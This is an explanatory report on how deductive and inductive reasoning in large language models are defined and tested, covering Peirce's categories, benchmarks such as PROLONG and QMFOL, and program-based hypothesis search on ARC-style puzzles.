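# Inductive and Deductive Reasoning in Large Language Models

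## What deduction and induction are, and how a test separates them

Deductive reasoning derives a conclusion that must be true if the premises, such as a stated rule, are true. Inductive reasoning infers a general rule from particular observations, which support the rule without guaranteeing it. Researchers apply both terms to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that converts a price at a stated exchange rate is reasoning deductively. If the model is instead given three prices with their conversions but no rate, and asked to convert a fourth, it must first infer the rate, and that step is inductive.

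Deduction has received more attention than induction. In *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of how language models form and test hypotheses, He and Chen write that most of the effort until then had gone into instruction-following and deduction.

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) gives a textbook example of deduction: all mammals have kidneys, all whales are mammals, so all whales have kidneys. The conclusion follows without examining any whales, and further facts about whales cannot undo it unless they show that a premise was false. In the paper's example of induction, every winged creature we have seen was a bird, so a new creature with wings is probably a bird. A single bat is enough to undermine this conclusion. The example combines two inferences, one from the creatures seen so far to a general rule about wings, and another from that rule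 to the new creature. Tests of induction in language models nearly always combine these two steps, which makes their results hard to interpret.

### Where abduction fits

A third term, abduction, means inferring an explanation for given observations. For example, if a car won't start and there is a puddle under the engine, one might infer that the radiator has probably sprung a leak. The term comes from the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who changed his definition over time, and present-day authors follow different versions of it.

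Peirce's early scheme uses three statements about balls in an urn (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Sanders Peirce*). The rule is that all the balls in this urn are red, the case is that these balls came from this urn, and the result is that these balls are red. Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case, induction infers the rule from the case and the result, and abduction infers the case from the rule and the result. *Beyond 'Aha!'* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds training tasks for language models on nearly the same plan. Each task leaves out the hypothesis, the rule or the observation, and the kind of reasoning depends on which one the model must infer.

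Peirce later turned the three into stages of scientific inquiry. In abduction we propose a hypothesis, in deduction we work out what else we should observe if it is true, and in induction we run experiments and compare the results with those predictions. In an example from He and Chen, who adopt this version, someone who has seen 99 white swans in Texas believes that all swans are white, and then meets a black one in New York. Revising the belief to "almost all swans are white" is induction on their account, because only the confidence has changed. Proposing that a swan's colour depends on its habitat is abduction, because the idea is new. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also treats generating new explanatory hypotheses as the defining feature of abduction, but it uses "induction" only for generalizing from observations.

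Other authors draw the line elsewhere. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, call any inference from observations to a general rule induction. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, define abduction as generating candidate hypotheses and then selecting the best, and they file under it a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another. The same piece of work can therefore carry quite different names:

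| Usage | Proposing a rule that fits the examples | Checking the rule against observations |
|---|---|---|
| He and Chen | abduction | induction |
| Chen and colleagues | induction | part of induction |
| Salimi and colleagues | abduction (generation) | abduction (selection) |

Philosophers have not settled how induction differs from abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) suggests that abduction relies on what would explain the data, while induction relies only on observed frequencies. By that criterion, someone who has seen many elephants, all grey, and concludes that all elephants are grey because this would best explain what they saw, has performed an abduction. Most people would call it a textbook example of induction. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had gone further in 1965, treating induction as a special case of abduction.

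Induction and abduction are much easier to distinguish from deduction than from each other. Unlike deductive conclusions, their conclusions go beyond what the premises contain and can be overturned by new information. The tests discussed below depend on that distinction, so this report uses "induction" for every inference from observations to a general rule, including inferences that some papers call abduction.

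### The two settings

Most tests that compare deduction and induction use a function f that turns an input x into an output y. The prompt, the text that the model receives, either states f or hides it. In the deductive setting of *Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the prompt states f and the model must apply it. In the inductive setting, the prompt instead shows a few pairs (x, y) that f produced. These pairs are in-context examples, meaning that they are in the prompt and the model uses them without any change to its parameters. Each worked example is called a "shot", so a "zero-shot" prompt has none.

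One example is a sum from the prompt for SolverLearner, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose for testing induction. In the deductive setting, the task is to add 76 and 76 in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7 and makes each place worth eight times the place to its right. Adding the right-hand digits, 6+6, gives twelve, which is one eight plus four, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 7+7+1 gives fifteen, which is one eight plus seven, so we write 7 and carry 1. The answer is 174, and anyone who accepts the rule has to accept it.

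In the inductive setting the prompt says that the base is unknown and that 76+76 is 174. Call the base b. The string 76 then stands for 7b+6, and 174 stands for b²+7b+4, so

2(7b + 6) = b² + 7b + 4

b² − 7b − 8 = 0

(b − 8)(b + 1) = 0

A base cannot be −1, so b = 8.

A prompt can also both state the base and include worked sums. Cheng and colleagues count this as the deductive setting because the prompt states the rule, though a model could in principle also learn something from the sums.

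### Why the examples rarely settle the rule

In a sense, the algebra is proof rather than induction. If 174 is the sum of 76 and 76 in some base, that base must be 8. The only uncertain part is the premise that 174 is such a sum, which came from the prompt's description of adding two numbers in an unknown base. Without that hint, a solver would have no grounds to assume it.

Suppose we give the single example 76+76=174 without saying that it is in base 8. The rule "take the ordinary sum and add 22" also fits, because 76+76 is 152 in everyday arithmetic and 152+22 is 174. The two rules give different answers for 36+33, which is 71 in base 8 but 91 under "ordinary sum plus 22", and nothing in the example favours one rule over the other.

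Suppose the prompt also includes a second pair, 25+13=40, which is correct in base 8 (5+3 makes one eight and nothing over, then 2+1+1 makes 4). This eliminates the rival rule, which predicts 38+22=60. But other rules fit both pairs, such as "add 22 if the ordinary sum is 100 or more, otherwise add 2." A third pair, 21+13=34, would eliminate that rule, which predicts 36, but someone could then write another rule with a special clause for the third pair. If every conceivable function is a candidate, this can continue as long as there are inputs that the examples have not covered.

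Restricting the candidate rules stops the regress. The hypothesis class is the set of rules that a task allows, and each rule in it is a hypothesis. The intended rule is identifiable when it is the only rule in the class that fits every example. In symbols, with H for the class, f for the intended rule and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) for the examples, f is identifiable when it is the only h in H such that h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. Cheng and colleagues give the example of two points, which fix a straight line but lie on infinitely many quadratic curves.

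Whether a rule can be identified depends on the examples as much as on the class. If the class is "addition in some base", 76+76=174 identifies base 8, but 21+13=34 holds in base 5 and every higher base because no column carries. Test designers therefore need sums whose results differ between bases, such as those Cheng and colleagues use for bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. The sum 76+76 would work, since it equals 174, 163, 152, 141 and EC in those bases, respectively (base 16 uses letters for digits above 9).

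Two differently written rules can also make the same predictions. Chen and colleagues, who treat non-unique answers as a defining feature of induction, give the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, … and accept both (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) as its rule. These formulas agree for every whole number n, so no further term could distinguish them, and a fair grader has to accept either. Base 8 and "ordinary sum plus 22", however, make different predictions, so at most one of them can be the rule that produced the data. A grader who compares the wording of the model's rule with a reference answer will wrongly reject an equivalent formula, while one who checks only the examples in the prompt will fail to distinguish base 8 from "ordinary sum plus 22".

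When several hypotheses fit, the standard account of how to weigh them is Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the observations, its likelihood is the probability of the observations if the hypothesis is true, and its posterior is its probability after the observations. The sums are a deterministic task, meaning that the same input always gives the same outcome, so each likelihood is either 1 or 0. Base 8 and "ordinary sum plus 22" both give the first pair a likelihood of 1, so someone who thought base 8 was fifty times as probable as its rival before seeing that pair should still think so afterwards. The second pair has a likelihood of 0 under the rival, so the rival's posterior drops to 0 whatever its prior was. The two-case rule, which adds 22 or 2 depending on the size of the sum, gives both pairs a likelihood of 1, so if we find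 it absurd, the reason must be in the prior, which is where a preference for simple rules enters.

### Finding the rule and applying it

Tests in the inductive setting usually give the model some example pairs and a new input, without requiring it to state the rule. For example, the model might be told that 76+76 is 174 and asked for 36+33. A model that uses the rule to answer has to find it and then apply it, and applying it is deduction. Cheng and colleagues object to this format because a low score might reflect either poor induction or poor application of the rule.

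A wrong answer to this question can come from a failure of either induction or deduction. If the model answers 69, it may have missed the unusual base, or it may have inferred base 8 but then added in base 10. An answer of 70 is the correct sum in base 9, so the model may have inferred the wrong base and added correctly, or inferred base 8 and got the last digit wrong. An answer of 91 would correctly apply the rule "ordinary sum plus 22". With a single pair in the prompt, only the hint about bases justifies marking that answer wrong.

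Right answers can be ambiguous too, though less often. For this question, the two-case rule gives 69+2, or 71, which is also the base 8 answer, so a model could use a false rule and still be correct. A solver can also answer correctly without identifying the rule, if all the hypotheses it has not ruled out agree on that input. Using several test questions on which plausible rival rules disagree makes such luck less likely.

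Induction still involves deduction even when the two steps are separated. To reject "ordinary sum plus 22" we had to work out that it predicts 60 for 25+13 and then compare that with 40. He and Chen point out that a reasoner who derives predictions unreliably may keep a bad hypothesis or reject a good one. A model that cannot add in base 8 will have trouble confirming that the base is 8, even if it readily proposes that hypothesis. But a test can spare the model the final application by asking for the rule itself and having a computer program apply it to the new inputs.

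Another way to look between the steps is to read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer. Early work prompted for it with either worked examples that spelled out their steps or, as Huang and Chang recount, just the instruction "Let's think step by step." If the model writes "the base is 8" and then adds incorrectly, the failure seems to lie in applying the rule. This interpretation assumes that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, which needs its own evidence.

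Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of thought by default. Hu and colleagues name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the early ones, and describe how reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct final answers, can lead a model to check its work, backtrack and correct itself. On the base-8 question, such a model might try base 9, find that 76+76 would then be 163, reject it and try base 8 before answering. The model then alternates between proposing, deducing and checking many times within a single reply, and a score for the final answer reflects all of these steps together.

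## Deriving consequences from stated rules

When the prompt states the rule, a model only has to apply it, but a correct answer does not prove that it did. A model can ignore both premises of the syllogism quoted earlier and answer from memory that whales have kidneys. Test designers therefore write programs that generate problems from bare symbols or invented words, so that the model cannot rely on memory.

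### How to build a test of deduction

A typical problem consists of facts, rules and a query, which is the statement that the model must either derive or report as unprovable. Suppose the facts are "Dax is a wug" and "Dax is blick", and there are three rules:

- Every wug is a tove.
- Every tove that is blick is a fep.
- Every fep is a zorp.

The query is whether Dax is a zorp. The derivation takes three steps:

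1. Dax is a wug, and every wug is a tove, so Dax is a tove.
2. Dax is a tove and is blick, so Dax is a fep.
3. Dax is a fep, and every fep is a zorp, so Dax is a zorp.

The proof depth of this problem is therefore 3. We could also have started from the query and worked back to the facts, which is called backward chaining. To show that Dax is a zorp, it is enough to show that Dax is a fep, for which we need "tove" and "blick".

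Changing one fact produces a matching problem whose conclusion can't be proved. If "Mip is blick" replaces "Dax is blick", step 1 still works but step 2 does not, and no other rule leads to "fep". The right answer is then "unprovable" rather than "false", because the prompt doesn't rule out that Dax is a zorp for some other reason.

Rules of this form, with one or more conditions and a single conclusion, are Horn clauses. An ordinary program can quickly work out what follows from them, so the generator can always compute the correct answer and the depth, and it can keep producing problems that were not in any model's training data.

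Generated problems can still contain superficial clues to the answer. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, examined one such generator and found that provable queries tend to appear more often in the text of the problem, with a correlation of 0.43, so a model could beat chance just by counting how often the query appears. They added near-copies of the problems with the opposite answer, which cut the correlation to 0.08.

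### PROLONG

Early tests of this kind stopped at a depth of about five. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested depths of up to 22. Their benchmark, PROLONG, uses the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program is a list of facts and rules, and the interpreter works out whether a query follows from them.

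One of their illustrations concerns office security. The first rule is

may_access(Employee, System) :- approved(System, Employee), trained(Employee).

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma between the two conditions means "and", so an employee may access a system if it is approved for them and they have had training. To show that Alice may use the HR portal, we need three more rules, which lead from approval to verification, then to a background check, and then to the fact that someone has confirmed Alice's identity. The employee comes first in "may_access" but second in "approved", so a solver has to keep track of the order. The benchmark itself replaces all these words with bare symbols.

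The logic is deliberately simple. There are no loops and no negation, and each property or relation has only one rule that can establish it, so a solver never has to choose between rules or back out of a dead end. The difficulty comes from size. Most rules have more than one condition, and many of those conditions need a rule of their own, so the proof branches as it deepens. The prompt grows with it, as these medians show (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write):

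| Depth | Rules | Facts | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,424.5 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

There are 100 programs for each even depth from 0 to 22, each with one provable and one unprovable query. That makes 1,200 programs and 2,400 queries, and guessing would score 50%. A standard Prolog interpreter answers even the largest in about half a second.

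Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026, so the scores predate the strongest models of late 2026. All eight were nearly perfect on shallow problems, which shows that they could read the notation. GPT-5.5, the best model, stayed accurate up to depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well through depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. Beyond depth 10, most models did no better than chance according to the paper's introduction, but were "approaching chance" according to its abstract.

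As depth increased, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 answered "unprovable" more often, whether or not a proof existed. GPT-5.5 showed a milder form of the same bias. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. It was right about 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, but its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 11% of those 91. GPT-5.5 was right about 84 unprovable queries at that depth, and its reasoning summaries cited the missing fact in 34 of them. In another 21, it cited as missing something that can be proved from the program. These figures on the models' reasoning are approximate because GPT-5.5 classified the reasoning and the researchers checked only a tenth of it by hand. They still suggest that many of the correct answers did not come from a correct derivation.

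The two smaller Qwen3.5 models, by contrast, often reached the limit on output length without giving an answer, even at depth 10. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might raise the scores.

### Depth or length?

Deeper problems in PROLONG are also longer, with a correlation of 0.97, so the main results cannot show whether depth or length causes the decline. A first regression attributed nearly all of it to length, but that estimate is unreliable because the two variables are so closely linked.

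Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked about intermediate conclusions as well as the final one. In the wug example, this would mean keeping all the facts and rules but asking whether Dax is a tove (depth 1) or a fep (depth 2). The prompt stays the same length while the depth varies. The table gives the average accuracy of four open-weight models in both versions.

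| Depth | Original programs: accuracy | Original programs: tokens | Shared programs: accuracy | Shared programs: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

When prompt length is held constant, accuracy falls by 17 percentage points from depth 0 to depth 10. At depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact, accuracy is about 14 points lower with the longer prompt. In a regression on the new data, depth and length both have significant effects of similar size.

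This separation covers only four models, not including GPT-5.5 or Claude, and prompts of about 2,600 tokens, far shorter than the 45,870 tokens at depth 20. A deeper query also needs more rules in total, so "depth" here still combines the length of the longest chain with the size of the whole proof.

Another benchmark suggests that the size of the proof matters a great deal. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao et al., 2026) generates logic problems, translates them into everyday English and tests whether models can tell if a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Its problems also reach depth 20, but a problem at that depth needs only 20 rules, compared with 1,820 in PROLONG, and prompts in the hardest setting average about 1,380 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.0% overall and GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort, scored 97.4%. Both models' accuracy held steady up to the greatest depth. So some models of early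 2026 could reliably follow twenty steps in a row when the proof required few other steps.

Zheng and colleagues also added distractors, rules that share terms with the problem but do not affect the answer. Adding twenty of them, about 600 tokens, reduced the accuracy of the older Qwen3-32B from 76.7% to 50.4%. With the same length of irrelevant filler instead, it still scored 75.7%. Nearly all of that model's drop therefore came from the rules looking relevant rather than from the added length. In PROLONG's shared programs, a shallow query leaves the model with dozens of similar-looking rules it does not need, which may explain part of the apparent effect of length.

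### How small errors compound

A long derivation can fail even if every step is quite reliable. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.98, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the probability of getting 20 steps right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

This equals GPT-5.5's score at depth 20, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 makes an error in 2% of its steps, partly because the questions have only two possible answers. If a model answers "unprovable" whenever it fails to complete a proof, it will be right about every unprovable query. An overall score of 67% would then mean that it completes the proof for only 34% of the provable ones, since (100 + 34)/2 = 67. Over twenty independent steps, that implies an error rate of about 5% per step, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

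A proof of depth 20 can take far more than 20 steps, because depth measures only the longest branch. The median proof at that depth uses 1,820 rules. If the model had to apply all of them correctly and its errors were independent, a 34% success rate would imply a reliability of about 0.9994 per rule. Both assumptions are doubtful, since a model can catch an error when it rechecks its work, and each lookup probably gets harder as the prompt grows. The calculation shows why accuracy can collapse even when no single step is difficult, but the actual error rate per step can't be inferred from the score.

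### Deduction in one pass and deduction written out

The models in PROLONG could write out their reasoning before answering. Language models that must answer immediately fail at much shallower depths because of how transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, produce text. A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. If the first token has to be the answer, the whole derivation must fit within a single pass. But if the model first writes "Dax is a tove", the next pass can use that sentence as though it were a fact in the prompt.

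The number of layers a model needs for a derivation depends on the method it uses. One method applies the rules to the facts in order, one step per layer. Given the fact A and the rules A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, this takes four layers to reach E. Another method combines the rules first. One layer merges neighbouring rules into A→C and C→E, and a second merges those into A→E, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the derivation's depth. But when rules have several conditions, the merged rules accumulate conditions, and the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially.

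Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch on Horn-clause puzzles and found signs of two methods in an 8-layer model. The answer became detectable after roughly log₂(proof depth) layers when each rule had one condition, but took about as many layers as the proof had steps when each rule had three.

They trained on puzzles up to depth 6 and tested on puzzles with a different structure, up to depth 12. These are the accuracies for puzzles with at most 30 propositions:

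| Layers | Depth 0–6, one pass | Depth 0–6, written out | Depth 7–12, one pass | Depth 7–12, written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

At the depths seen in training, models with enough layers did as well answering directly as they did writing out the steps. At greater depths, writing out the steps still worked better. The result also depended on training the model to answer each puzzle both directly and step by step. A 32-layer model trained only to answer directly scored just 61.6% at the trained depths. These were also toy models trained only on such puzzles, with labels marking each symbol as a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

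General-purpose models do not seem to acquire this skill from ordinary training. When Vompa and Tammet gave the same kind of puzzle to existing models of about 30 billion parameters and allowed only a direct answer, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, from depth 2 onwards. Qwen 3 scored above 90% when it could write out the steps. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) reports a similar result with Horn clauses made of invented words. The eight models tested, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, had to answer with little or no reasoning. Most did well with four rules, but with 32 rules all eight scored within four percentage points of chance.

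Writing helps a model only to the extent that it writes out the proof. On PROLONG, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, even when the program was 62,000 tokens long and the proof needed all of its rules. The models are therefore very unlikely to have gone through the entire derivation.

### Sensitivity to wording and content

A deduction depends only on the form of its premises, so it should not matter whether they are familiar or even true. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 11 tasks, each with a counterfactual rule that departs from the usual convention. For example, the models had to add in base 9, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or run programs in "ThonPy", an invented version of Python in which lists start at position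 1 instead of 0.

To check that a model understood the altered rule, Wu and colleagues also asked it easy questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. On the main tasks, the models mostly did better than chance under the altered rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the familiar ones. Addition in base 9 uses the same carrying procedure as in base 10, so a model that had learned the general procedure should have done about equally well in both. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures specific to the usual conditions. MatheMagic, a later test discussed below, changes the meaning of the arithmetic symbols.

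In the more recent QMFOL tests, Zheng and colleagues gave models the same logical structures as statements about food, animals, universities or mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, scored 96.7% on the university versions and 77.9% on the mathematical ones, while the best two models' scores varied by less than two points between topics. In one problem, a premise stated that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the proposed conclusion was that no natural number is a Mersenne number (a number of the form 2ⁿ − 1). The premises don't settle this, so the right answer is "unknown". DeepSeek-V3.2 used the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "true". Using that knowledge might be sensible outside the test, but the task was to rely on the premises alone.

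Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also less accurate when the correct answer was "false" (67.5%) than when it was "true" (98.0%), and most of its errors on the "false" problems were answers of "unknown". Zheng and colleagues suggest that models tend to reason forward from the premises. Forward reasoning can reach a true conclusion directly, but refuting a false one requires deriving something that contradicts it.

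Jiang and Zhai used pairs of problems that differ only in wording. Each problem gives statements, in shuffled order, about neighbours in a line of people, and the model must say whether one person is in front of another. The second version replaces some statements with equivalent ones, such as "Bob is behind Amy" for "Amy is in front of Bob". On problems with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs and exactly one right in another 32.7%.

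Similar average scores can hide this instability. GPT-5 mini was right on one wording and wrong on the other in about a third of the pairs, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy across all lengths of line was 70.0% on the original wording and 72.0% on the alternative. Vocabulary also affected accuracy. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version from 93.1% to 70.9%, largely because it answered "yes" far too often.

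Each of these problems can be solved from a single statement, because the question always concerns the two people at the ends of the line. If Amy is one of them and a statement puts her in front of anyone, she must be at the front. The problems therefore do not measure depth of inference, which makes the inconsistency more striking, although the models in this part of the study answered with little or no reasoning. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort got over 99% of both versions right for lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the alternative, though Jiang and Zhai also reworded the statements differently at that length.

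### Computer-checked proofs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The deduction is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The newsletter *Understanding AI* covered the proof that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

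A proof checker such as Lean starts from a few axioms and a fixed set of inference rules. It accepts a step only if the step follows by those rules from the axioms, the definitions and what the proof has already established. If the whole proof passes, the theorem as formally stated follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do that by reading the statement and its definitions, without reading the proof. The guarantee holds whether the proof came from a lucky guess or a careful derivation.

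For that reason, a correct proof of 17 million lines does not imply that a model can write 17 million lines without a mistake. Even if each line were right with probability 0.999999, the chance of getting them all right unchecked would be about one in 24 million. With a checker, the author can discard or repair a rejected step and try again. Suppose the model from the earlier calculation, which gets 98% of its steps right, has every step checked as it is written. If each new attempt is also right 98% of the time, a 20-step derivation takes 20/0.98, or about 20.4, attempts on average, and every accepted step is valid. In PROLONG, by contrast, a mistake in the middle of the reasoning can pass unnoticed into the answer.

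But finding a proof also requires search, which PROLONG leaves out. In PROLONG, only one rule can establish each conclusion, so the next step is always clear. In mathematics there are always countless valid steps, nearly all of them useless. From "Dax is a wug" we may validly infer "Dax is a wug or a teapot", and a checker would accept this step even if it didn't help the proof. Someone has to decide which intermediate statements are worth trying to prove. In this case that was partly Alpöge, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Choosing an intermediate statement often means making a conjecture, and a mathematician may do this by inductive reasoning, noticing a pattern in a few cases and guessing that it always holds before trying to prove it.

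## Proposing and refining rules from examples in the prompt

A rule inferred from a few examples should at least fit those examples, and a computer can check this if the rule is written as a program. Two studies from 2023 used this idea to build methods for induction. A language model proposes rules, an ordinary program tests them on the examples in the prompt, and the model revises the rules that fail.

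### The procedure, with an example

The methods differ in detail, but they broadly follow these steps:

1. Show the model the example pairs and ask for several hypotheses in words.
2. Have the model turn each hypothesis into a short program.
3. Run each program on the example inputs and compare its outputs with the given ones.
4. If a program reproduces all the examples, run it on the new input and return the result.
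5. If none does, show the model what went wrong, ask for a revision and test again. After a set number of rounds, use the program that fits the most examples.

Chen and colleagues give four pairs of lists that follow a single hidden rule. Suppose a model proposes three hypotheses: reverse the list, move the last number to the front, or swap the smallest and largest numbers. Running the three programs gives these outputs:

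| Input | Required output | Reverse | Last to front | Swap smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3,4,5] | [5,2,3,4,1] | [5,4,3,2,1] ✗ | [5,1,2,3,4] ✗ | [5,2,3,4,1] ✓ |
| [5,9] | [9,5] | [9,5] ✓ | [9,5] ✓ | [9,5] ✓ |
| [3,3,4] | [4,3,3] | [4,3,3] ✓ | [4,3,3] ✓ | [4,3,3] ✓ |
| [4,1,9,8,7,0,5,3] | [3,1,9,8,7,0,5,4] | [3,5,0,7,8,9,1,4] ✗ | [3,4,1,9,8,7,0,5] ✗ | [4,1,0,8,7,9,5,3] ✗ |

The swap of smallest and largest fits three pairs out of four, so it goes into the next round. Its program might look like this:

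```python
def transform(xs):
    i = xs.index(min(xs))
    j = xs.index(max(xs))
    xs[i], xs[j] = xs[j], xs[i]
    return xs
```

The words left open which occurrence of the smallest number to use when it repeats, and writing the program settles this. In [3,3,4], Python's `index` picks the first 3. A program that picked the second would return [3,4,3] and fit only two pairs.

In the second round, the model receives the failed example with the required output and its program's output. The 9 and the 0 should have stayed in place, while the 4 and the 3, the first and last numbers in the list, should have changed places. This suggests a rule of swapping the first and last numbers, which fits all four pairs and turns a new list such as [7,2,8,6] into [6,2,8,7].

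The model proposes hypotheses by induction, and the computer deduces what each one predicts. The computer can test a hypothesis only on the examples it has, so without the fourth pair, the procedure would have stopped in the first round and returned the wrong rule.

### Hypothesis Search

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tried the procedure with GPT-4 on 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4 received the grids as arrays of numbers.

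For each puzzle, GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses and condensed them to eight. It then wrote eight programs for each of these and revised them for up to three rounds. The revisions changed only the program, so they could correct a coding error but were little help when the hypothesis was wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried versions in which a person picked a correct hypothesis from the 64 or GPT-4 started from a person's description of the rule.

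| Method | Puzzles solved (of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 17 |
| 64 programs, no hypotheses in words | 23 |
| Eight hypotheses condensed from 64 | 30 |
| A person picks a correct hypothesis from the 64 | 33 |
| A person writes the hypothesis | 45 |

GPT-4 proposed a correct hypothesis for 49 of the 100 puzzles and turned it into a correct program for 33 of those. Even when given a human-written description of the rule, it wrote a working program for fewer than half of the puzzles. It did much worse when it had to apply the description itself instead of writing a program, solving only 19.

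Most of the gain seems to have come from the revisions. Before any feedback, the condensed hypotheses solved 24 puzzles, barely more than the 23 GPT-4 solved by writing programs directly, apparently also without feedback. Three rounds of feedback raised the total to 30. With only 100 puzzles, differences of a few points could be chance. An older search program that used no language model, written by a programmer known as Icecuber, solved 43 of the same puzzles.

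### Iterative refinement, and rules that a model cannot follow

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, used the feedback to revise the rule itself, as in the list example. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on four kinds of task:

- ACRE: infer which objects, called Blickets, set off a machine.
- MiniSCAN: infer from 14 examples how to translate invented commands into sequences of symbols.
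- List Functions: infer how one list of numbers becomes another.
- MiniARC: solve ARC-style puzzles on grids of five by five cells.

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which a method got every unseen example right.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Majority vote over five direct answers | 29.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 13.1 |
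| Up to three rounds, GPT-4 as its own checker | 32.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 9.2 |
| One rule, no revision | 45.0 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 3.8 |
| Best of five rules, no revision | 48.0 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 9.2 |
| Best of five rules per round, up to three rounds | 59.0 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 14.6 |

Taking a majority vote over five direct answers did not improve results. Generating five rules and using a program to choose the best worked better than generating one, and revising the rules helped further. But more candidates did not always help. On MiniSCAN, three rounds with one rule each reached 95%, compared with 85% for five rules per round. Qiu and colleagues suggest that choosing rules by how well they fit the examples can favour ones that generalize badly.

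Direct answers look better on a more lenient measure, the average share of unseen examples that a method gets right. On MiniSCAN they scored 61.7% by that measure, though they got no task completely right. This suggests that GPT-4 often answered correctly without using the underlying rule. On MiniARC, direct answers beat the refined rules on this measure, 33.1% to 18.7%.

Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4, instead of the interpreter, to apply the rules it had found. Accuracy fell on all four tasks. On MiniSCAN, the share of fully solved tasks fell from over 80% to nearly zero. Applying a MiniSCAN rule can mean using it repeatedly on parts of its own output, so one mistake makes the final answer wrong. Qiu and colleagues expected a language model to do worse than an interpreter, but they found the size of the gap puzzling, since a person who has worked out a rule can usually use it.

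GPT-4 therefore did better at finding rules (induction) than at applying them (deduction), and a test that scored only its final answers would have underrated the rules it found.

### What a checker adds beyond more attempts

A simpler way to use extra computing power is to ask the same question again. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

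1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 probability of success, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is about 47%. With a probability of 0.001, it is only 0.6%, so repetition helps little on problems that are hard for the model. We would also need a way to recognize the right attempt. A checker can do that, and it can also identify errors in the other attempts so that the model can use this feedback to improve the next one.

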